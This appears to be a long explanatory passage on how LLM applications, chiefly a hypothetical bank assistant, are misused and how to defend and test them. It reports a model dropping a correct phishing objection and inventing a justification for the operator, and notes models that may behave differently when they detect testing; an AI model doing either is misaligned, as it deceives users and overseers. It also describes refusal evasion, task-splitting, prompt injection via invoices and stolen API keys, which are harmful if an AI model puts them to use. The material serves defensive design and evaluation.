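In another case, an operator wanted to send account notices to tens of millions of email addresses. The model at first correctly objected, calling the plan "phishing-adjacent" and warning that people who had never signed up would receive the notices. The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the same service. The model withdrew its objection and made up a reason why the dataset names referred to other companies. Public complaints about the service's unwanted invitations went back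 to 2009, so a check outside the conversation would have given good reason to doubt the claim.

Attackers did not get past every refusal. Several models required written proof of permission, and one agreed to look for weaknesses but not to change anything on the system. But attackers can switch models after a refusal. When a model refused to help attack apps on the messaging service Telegram, one attacker switched to an "uncensored" model, which does not refuse such requests. The attacker's AI agent later copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users.

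These logs are better evidence of how misuse happens than of how often it succeeds. They probably leave out attackers who protect their computers well and people who gave up after one refusal. Skill still mattered, since beginners produced tools that worked poorly and were hard to improve, while experts used the models to build very effective ones.

If the bank's assistant refuses to write a scam message, the scammer can have another model write it. But no other company's model can look up the bank's customers or freeze their cards, so the bank prevents more harm by protecting its data and tools than by making the assistant's refusals stricter.

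### Campaigns made of ordinary requests

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, which it describes in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, but they mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They recruited local people who apparently didn't know about the Russian connection, and much of what the organisation published was the recruits' own research, as Antoniuk explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

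*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and write updates for their superiors. The Iranian campaign involved seven invented journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026). Some of the Russian claims spread widely enough to draw official denials, while the Iranian operators' social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

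A filter that checks one message at a time has little chance of detecting such a campaign, because millions of people ask for help with a progress report or an opinion article. The request doesn't show that the journalist does not exist, or that the manager who will read the report works for a propaganda operation.

Computer attackers divide their work for the same reason. Cisco Talos describes a toolkit called Hephaestus that split each attack among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which received the full objective. Its operators ran campaigns over several months and broke into systems, mostly in Southeast Asia. The researchers found little or no sign that any model had objected.

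A group of fraudsters could ask the bank's application what happens when a customer loses a phone, how staff recognise a caller and how long a card stays frozen. Honest customers ask each of these questions every day, so only the combination is suspicious, and the group can hide it by splitting the questions between several accounts.

### Using an application for something else

Some misuse involves no harmful content. In distillation, for example, a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies of trying to copy Claude's capabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The questions in such a campaign can be ordinary ones that filters for weapons or computer attacks aren't designed to block. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026),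 which covers December 2025 to August 2026, a distillation case was the only misuse that involved the company's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

The bank is more likely to attract people who want a free general-purpose chatbot. Suppose a small company sends 10,000 translation jobs a day through the bank's support chat, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At GPT-6.1 Terra's prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the bank would pay $60 a day for these jobs, twice what it pays for all the input in its own 300-token prompts.

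A system prompt rule that limits topics would stop much of this, since models usually follow such rules. The bank's software can also cap the length of replies. With a 300-token limit, the assistant can still answer nearly every banking question but is poorly suited to translating long documents.

### Stolen data and stolen keys

An application identifies itself to the model's provider with an API key, a secret string of characters that also determines who pays. Anthropic describes a group of criminals, probably affiliates of the ShinyHunters collective, who stole API keys while breaking into companies. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

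A thief who has a bank's API key can send requests straight to the model provider, bypassing most of the bank's safeguards, including its system prompt and guard models. Only the provider's own safeguards still apply, and the provider sees the activity under the bank's name.

The bank may not notice the theft from its bill either. Suppose it has set a limit of 150,000 requests a day and normally sends 100,000. The thief can send 50,000 a day without exceeding the limit, or more than a million in three weeks. If those requests were as short as the bank's own, with 300 tokens of input and 150 of output, they would add only about $1,100 to the bill. The bank can better protect itself by keeping the key out of any software that customers download, replacing it regularly and, if the provider allows, restricting it to the bank's own servers.

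The criminals also used Claude to steal more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records. In another case, they broke into a software supplier and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A bank can therefore lose data through a supplier even if nobody attacks the bank's own assistant.

### Why prompt injection persists

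An attacker can carry out a prompt injection without ever using the application, by planting instructions in an invoice, web page or email that the application later reads. Criminals already do this. Anthropic's list of methods used by opportunistic attackers includes prompt injection against LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different models, and OpenClaw, which people use to run AI agents.

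An older problem with databases shows why this is hard to fix. Attackers used to type database commands into website forms, and careless programs ran them. Programmers solved this by sending the program's command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database treats the text only as a value, even if it contains the word "delete".

A language model receives the bank's instructions, the customer's question and the invoice as one sequence of tokens, with no separate input like the database's. Training can make the model less likely to follow an instruction in an invoice, but can't rule it out the way the separate input does for the database.

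The bank also can't tell the model to ignore everything in the invoice, since the assistant has to read "Pay by 30 June" to tell the customer when the payment is due.

Test results give only a rough idea of the risk from the bank's invoices. McCauley and colleagues' average of 69.6% covers conflicting instructions in a tool's output, while OpenAI's 99.99% for GPT-6 Astra covers only instructions from users.

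US government bodies don't expect a complete solution soon. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) concludes that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards. GAO also cites a finding by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets US computer security standards, that nobody can fully secure any AI system. One reason given is that these systems can't easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious instructions.

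### Limiting what the assistant can do

Since some attacks will succeed, the bank should decide what a manipulated assistant would be able to do. A simple way to think about this is

expected loss = number of successful attacks × average loss per attack

Better models and filters make attacks less likely to succeed. Narrow permissions limit the damage a successful attack can do, even if the attacker has full control of the model's output.

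Suppose a bank's assistant looks up balances with a tool that accepts any account number. One successful attack could then expose any customer's balance. The bank can instead build a tool that accepts no account number. When the model calls this tool, ordinary program code takes the account from the customer's login and returns only that account's balance. An instruction to look up a neighbour's account fails because the tool cannot look up any other account.

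Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* recommends this approach in response to the Talos findings. Convective sells AI systems to businesses, so it has an interest in the subject, but it cites similar guidance from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. OWASP advises developers to have the systems behind the model check permission instead of relying on the model.

The hidden instruction in the uploaded invoice does little harm if the assistant can only show the customer's recent payments to that same customer. The instruction becomes dangerous if the assistant can also send emails or open web addresses, because the payment details can then reach the attacker. The bank can avoid this combination by having a separate model call read the invoice without access to any tools or account data. That call returns only the sender, the amount, the due date and the account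 to pay, and code checks that each has the right form.

Even with this arrangement, a malicious invoice could make the model return a wrong account number that looks valid. Narrow permissions also don't prevent the assistant from writing harmful text, such as a scam message, because it needs no tools to do so. The bank still depends on the model's refusals and on filters to stop such text.

### Identity checks and human confirmation

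The attackers in the Talos logs succeeded mainly because models accepted claims they couldn't check. The bank's software can check many such claims. If someone writes "I'm her husband and she asked me to do this", the software can require a code from the account holder's phone before carrying out the request, so the assistant doesn't have to judge whether the story is true.

These checks matter partly because weak logins make attacks easy. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker used stolen passwords to get into devices that had weak passwords and didn't ask for a second proof of identity.

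A check at login is not always enough. After a customer logs in, the application stores a token that keeps the session open, and anyone who steals it can act as that customer. The criminals Anthropic investigated extracted more than 2,100 sets of these tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. The bank should therefore ask customers to prove their identity again before a large transfer or a change of phone number, even if they logged in a minute ago.

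Human confirmation adds a person's decision to the model's. Before a transfer, the customer could check the amount and recipient and press a button to confirm. Program code has to take these details directly from the transfer order, because an attacker who has manipulated the model can also make a summary written by the model look right.

Confirmation protects customers from a manipulated assistant but doesn't stop a malicious user, who will approve the request. One attacker in the Talos logs had approved 121 kinds of command in advance so that the AI could work with few interruptions. Honest users can also become careless if they have to confirm too many actions, so the bank could ask for confirmation when money leaves the account or contact details change, but not when the customer checks a balance.

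Confirmation by employees is much more expensive. If 2% of the bank's requests led to an action that needed an employee's approval, and each approval took one minute, the bank would need about 33 hours of staff time every day. It would have to reserve employee approval for a small number of unusual or costly actions. Freezing a card should probably not require it, because a delay helps the thief and the bank can reverse a mistaken freeze.

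### Limits on use

Limiting the number of messages slows several kinds of misuse. Suppose each account can send 50 messages a day, far more than most people need. Someone who wanted 100,000 answers to train another model would need 2,000 days with one account, or 20 days with 100 accounts. The limit also reduces how often an attacker can retry after a refusal.

The limit works only as well as the bank's control over accounts. A person can often open several accounts with a public chatbot, but opening a bank account usually requires proof of identity. The bank should therefore offer its assistant only to customers who have logged in. To help people who have lost access to their accounts, it could provide a separate assistant with general information, a lower limit and no access to customer data.

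Limits are much less effective against a campaign that needs only a few answers. The fraudsters asking about identity checks might finish after ten messages. A low limit could also stop an honest customer in the middle of an emergency, so the bank should let customers report a lost card even after they reach the limit.

### Watching accounts instead of single messages

Account monitoring can find patterns that a filter for single messages misses. Suppose 10 of the 40,000 customers who use the assistant are planning fraud. The odds that a given customer is one of them start at 1 to 3,999. Suppose also that a certain kind of question is three times as likely to come from a fraudster as from an honest customer. After *n* such questions from the same customer, the odds are

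3ⁿ to 3,999

One question raises the probability of fraud only to 0.08%, which is far too low to justify blocking the customer. After eight questions, the odds of fraud are 6,561 to 3,999, a probability of 62%, which is high enough for an employee to review the account.

This calculation assumes that each question provides independent evidence. But an honest customer who has just received a scam message may ask several questions about fraud in a row, so the evidence builds up more slowly than calculated. The bank should use the result to decide which accounts an employee reviews, not to close accounts automatically. It also has to store conversations for longer, which creates another collection of private data that someone could steal.

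Model providers already monitor accounts on a large scale. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to computer attacks between March 2025 and March 2026. We can't judge from this number how well the company's monitoring works, because nobody knows how many similar accounts it missed. Guru and colleagues also question the assumption that attackers' technical sophistication shows how dangerous they are. If they are right, the bank shouldn't reserve its attention for customers whose messages look technically advanced.

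Anthropic reports no malicious computer activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against it. The safeguards may be working, but attackers may also have had less time to misuse these newer models, or may have misused them undetected.

Monitoring often works too slowly to prevent the first harm. The thieves used the stolen key for about three weeks, and the Hephaestus campaigns lasted for months. Attackers can also adapt. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents automatically rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. A bank that looks only for known patterns would have trouble keeping up with such a group.

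Even a provider that watches its accounts closely sees only part of a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers seldom stay on one platform and sometimes use several AI models at different stages of an operation. They may write a scam message with one company's model, translate it with another's and use the bank's assistant only to find out when the fraud team is available. The bank would have a record of just one harmless question, but it can connect that question with later events in its own systems that the model's provider can't see, such as a login from a new device or a transfer to a new recipient.

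## How should an application be tested?

The bank should test the complete assistant, because a change that improves one part can damage another. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested two small open models on three tasks with 30 cases each. Stricter rules about the output format helped both models extract data in the right structure. But when Commey added generic rules to the user's prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B went from passing 26 of the 30 cases to passing 9 on the task of answering from documents with citations. A developer who tested only data extraction would have missed this drop, although its exact size is unreliable because many of the cases were variations on a few originals.

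### A grid of versions and requests

The bank can build its assistant in three ways (zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned) and test each with and without safeguards, which makes six versions. All six should use the same underlying model, or the results will mix the effect of the method with the effect of the model. "Without safeguards" means turning off the guard models and removing the safety rules from the system prompt, but the refusals that the model's maker trained into it remain.

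Each version then receives six kinds of requests:

| Kind of request | Example | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "What does a replacement card cost?" | The correct fee |
| Reworded | "How much will you charge me for a new card?" | The correct fee |
| Noisy | "waht dose a new crad cost" | The correct fee |
| Out-of-scope | "How do I declare rental income?" | A reply that the assistant can't help with tax |
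| Harmful | A request for a text message that imitates the bank | No usable help |
| Harmless but sounds harmful | "How do thieves get into bank accounts?" | A useful answer |

The test also needs several wordings of each harmful request. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), small changes to a prompt reversed more than 20% of refusals for some kinds of harmful text and none for others.

Testing without safeguards can reveal problems in the model that a guard would hide. Suppose the zero-shot version complies with 5% of harmful requests and the fine-tuned version with 40%. If a guard stops 90% of the harmful answers from each, the rates fall to 0.5% and 4%. The bank might accept 4% without noticing that fine-tuning had removed much of the model's own resistance to harmful requests, which the bank would need whenever the guard failed.

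IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's technology and media regulator, also recommends testing an application as a whole and with individual components switched off. It warns that a correct answer can hide a fault, for instance when the application retrieved the wrong document but the model answered correctly from its training data.

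The grid produces 36 scores, which the bank should not average into one. *CASPER* (2026) builds on the argument that developers should look for losses within groups of related requests, because an overall score is too coarse and a single failed request provides too little information.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If the bank uses 300 requests of each kind and runs each three times, testing the six versions takes 32,400 calls. At GPT-6.1 Terra's prices, with 300 tokens of input and 150 of output per call, the calls would cost about $34. Writing the requests and checking the results would cost far more.

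A language model can score most of the answers. But NAAIMES, a network of government AI evaluators in ten jurisdictions, advises checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample (*Best Practice*, 2026).

### What does a test without failures prove?

Suppose the fine-tuned version with safeguards refuses all 300 harmful requests. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the application fails on a share *p* of such requests, then

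chance of no failures in *n* trials = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this chance is 4.9%. A clean result would therefore be unlikely if the failure rate were above 1%, but quite possible if it were lower. The rule of three gives the highest rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence:

upper limit ≈ 3 / *n*

Whether 1% is good enough depends on the kind of request. A 1% failure rate means one harmful answer for the 100 harmful requests the bank might receive each day, and 1,000 wrong answers for 100,000 ordinary requests. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the bank would need 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

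Detecting rare failures takes very large tests. If an application fails on 0.01% of prompts, a test needs about 92,000 prompts to detect a failure with 99.99% confidence. IMDA's guide mistakenly states that roughly 10,000 would be enough, but a test of that size would find no failures 37% of the time.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real requests and are independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats all paraphrases of a question as one group when calculating uncertainty. If the bank's 300 trials were 100 requests in three wordings each, and the wordings always passed or failed together, the upper limit would be 3%.

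### From one attempt to a hundred

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent. Suppose one harmful request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but someone who picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts. The bank may also suspend the account after a few attempts.

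The formula overestimates the success rate in Guo and colleagues' tests of GPT-5-Mini. In those tests, 0.4% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, at least one of 52 would succeed in about 19% of tasks. The testers succeeded in only 11.7% of tasks, which suggests that the successes were concentrated in certain tasks.

The bank should therefore measure the effect of persistence directly. If it limits customers to 50 messages a day, it can give testers 50 messages for each harmful goal and report the share of goals they achieve.

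### Testers who adapt to the defence

Some testers should be free to change their approach after each refusal. A fixed list of attacks includes only those that someone has already thought of, and developers can keep adjusting a filter until it blocks everything on the list.

IMDA describes such a test of AskMax, the customer service chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport. A program from the company Prism Eval wrote attacks in six categories, including social engineering and illegal activities. A language model scored the chatbot's replies, and the program used the scores to refine its next attempts.

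People who know the application can find other weaknesses. The testing company Advai tested CheckMate, a WhatsApp service that helps users identify scams, with attacks from several public collections, including 300 samples from one and 100 from another. Advai also wrote 386 prompts specifically for CheckMate, using methods such as role play and doctored content. According to IMDA, these tailored tests were essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service. The bank could ask its fraud team to write similar prompts, since the team knows what stories criminals tell.

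The bank still needs the fixed list to compare versions, because adaptive testers may try harder or have more luck with one version than with another.

### Why the test requests must be new

A model may have seen public test questions during training, in which case its score partly reflects memory. The sharp drop in Qwen3Guard's detection rate on Young's new prompts may be an example. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen.

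Developers can also spoil the bank's test by rewriting the prompt every time it fails one of the 300 requests, because the final score then shows how well they fitted the prompt to those requests. They should use one set of requests during development and set another aside until they have finished. The prompt's examples and the fine-tuning data should not include any of the reserved requests or close copies of them. Customer messages that arrived after the bank collected its training data are a good source for the reserved set, once staff have removed personal details.

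### Running each request more than once

Because a model's answers vary, one run can miss a fault. If the assistant gives a harmful answer to a certain request 20% of the time, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time, five runs will miss it 33% of the time, and ten runs will miss it 11% of the time. Setting the model to always choose the most probable token reduces the variation but may not remove it. Commey notes that hardware and the grouping of requests on a server can also change the output.

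However, three runs of 300 requests are not worth 900 different requests. If the results of two runs of the same request have a correlation of *r*, then

equivalent number of single-run requests = *nk* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

for *n* requests with *k* runs each. With a correlation of 0.8, three runs of 300 requests are worth about 346 requests. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for analysing test results, cites a finding that standard errors can be more than three times as large once testers account for such repetition.

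### Comparing two versions on the same requests

Suppose the bank gives the same 200 ordinary messages to a zero-shot version (A) and a few-shot version (B):

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A correct** | 168 | 4 |
| **A wrong** | 16 | 12 |

A gets 172 right (86%) and B gets 184 right (92%). If each version had received a different set of 200 messages, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6.1 points, so the 6-point gap could be due to chance, such as one set being easier.

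When both versions are tested on the same messages, the bank can ignore the 180 that both got right or both got wrong and compare the versions on the other 20. If A and B were equally good, each of those 20 would be as likely to favour A as B, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would happen only about 1.2% of the time. The 16 to 4 result in B's favour is therefore fairly good evidence that B is better.

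The evidence weakens if the bank compares all six versions and picks the largest difference. Six versions make 15 pairs, and a simple correction divides the usual 5% threshold by 15, giving 0.33%, which the 1.2% result would no longer fall below. The bank can avoid this by deciding beforehand which one or two comparisons matter.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends accounting for both the number of comparisons and the fact that the models answer the same questions. When *evalci* corrected one public ranking for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer statistically significant.

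### What happens when the provider updates the model?

An update can make an application worse for some customers even if it raises average accuracy. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied negative flips, which are answers that were right before an update and wrong after it. In their five main pairs of small open models, the newer version was on average 4 to 20 points more accurate. But on one set of programming tasks, each update broke at least 6% of the solutions that the old model had got right (17 to 40 solutions out of 121 to 296). If 6% of the bank's 90,000 correct daily answers became wrong, 5,400 customers a day would be affected.

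Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that would let an application send risky requests back to the old model. No sign worked for every task and update. Sending back 10% of requests clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they describe in detail.

Recent model updates can cause less disruption. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used models to judge whether search results were relevant. With one prompt, only 2.3% of judgements got worse between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. With another prompt, the rate was much higher for nearly all model families, so the effect of an update depends partly on the prompt.

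The format of answers can change as well. When *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gave the same programming requests to several Claude models, Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Either change could break software that expects a fixed format. Sonnet 4's code for one database function passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The paper suggests that a hidden change by the provider was the cause, but ordinary randomness could also explain a single failure.

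Refusals can weaken too. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested older and newer models from four families on the same 726 harmful prompts, half of which included an image. People rated the answers, and the table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Older and newer model | All prompts | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19%, 27% | 30%, 26% | 9%, 27% |
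| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9%, 19% | 12%, 20% | 5%, 19% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62%, 55% | 63%, 60% | 61%, 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39%, 34% | 31%, 33% | 47%, 35% |

(Their text gives lower rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which would make those increases larger.)

A bank that tested only text would have concluded that GPT-5 was slightly safer than GPT-4o, and would have missed that attacks with images succeeded three times as often on GPT-5. Different people rated the two generations of models, which may explain some of the changes, but stricter raters alone can't explain why two model families got worse and two got better.

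*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found more stability. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance stayed below 0.12% on a collection of statements about demographic groups, and unnecessary refusals rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%. The prompts in Ford and colleagues' study came from experienced attackers, so they probably exposed weaknesses that this collection did not. The bank can use a model family's past record to roughly predict the test results, but it still needs to run the test.

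### What official guidance covers

IMDA's guide is the closest match for the bank because it covers whole applications. Most other official documents cover only part of the problem. NIST's January 2026 draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers how to choose, run and report automated tests. NAAIMES builds on that draft but leaves out attacks on safeguards and tests of AI agents, so it offers little help with the harmful requests in the grid.

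Another NIST draft, from August 2026, proposes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A test of its own suits the bank better than a standard one, because no public test contains the bank's fees, its categories or the frauds its customers face.

### Testing after release

The bank should keep a frozen set of important requests and past failures, and run it after any change to the model, the prompt or the main documents, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends. The purpose is to find new errors, weaker refusals or leaks of private data, so the answers don't have to match the old ones word for word.

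Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases for a set that developers can run after every change, but 50 can be too few to reveal a real loss. If an update broke 2.3% of answers, as in the Gemini example, a set of 50 would show no broken answers 31% of the time, compared with 1% for a set of 200. Providers can also make changes without announcing them, so the bank should run the frozen set on a schedule as well. IMDA recommends running a smaller selection of tests for routine checks and repeating the original tests after a significant change.

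Even frequent tests can't reproduce everything that customers do. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, notes that some models can detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use. The report divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people experience it, security, legal compliance and wider effects on society. It also finds that monitoring methods are immature and that experts haven't agreed on how often to check.

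A simple start for the bank is to have staff review 200 randomly chosen conversations a day. If 1% of answers are wrong, they will find about two errors a day. If the error rate doubles, they will find about four, but they would also find four or more on one day in seven if the rate had not changed. Over a week, doubling the rate raises the expected number of errors from 14 to 28, and chance alone would produce 28 or more less than once in 1,000 weeks. A random sample this small will rarely include a harmful request, so staff also need to review conversations that the guards flagged or customers complained about.

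The reviews also show how customers' requests are changing. If people start asking about a new savings product, the bank should add those questions to its tests. It should report the results for these questions separately at first, because adding harder questions to the old set would lower the score even if the assistant had not changed.
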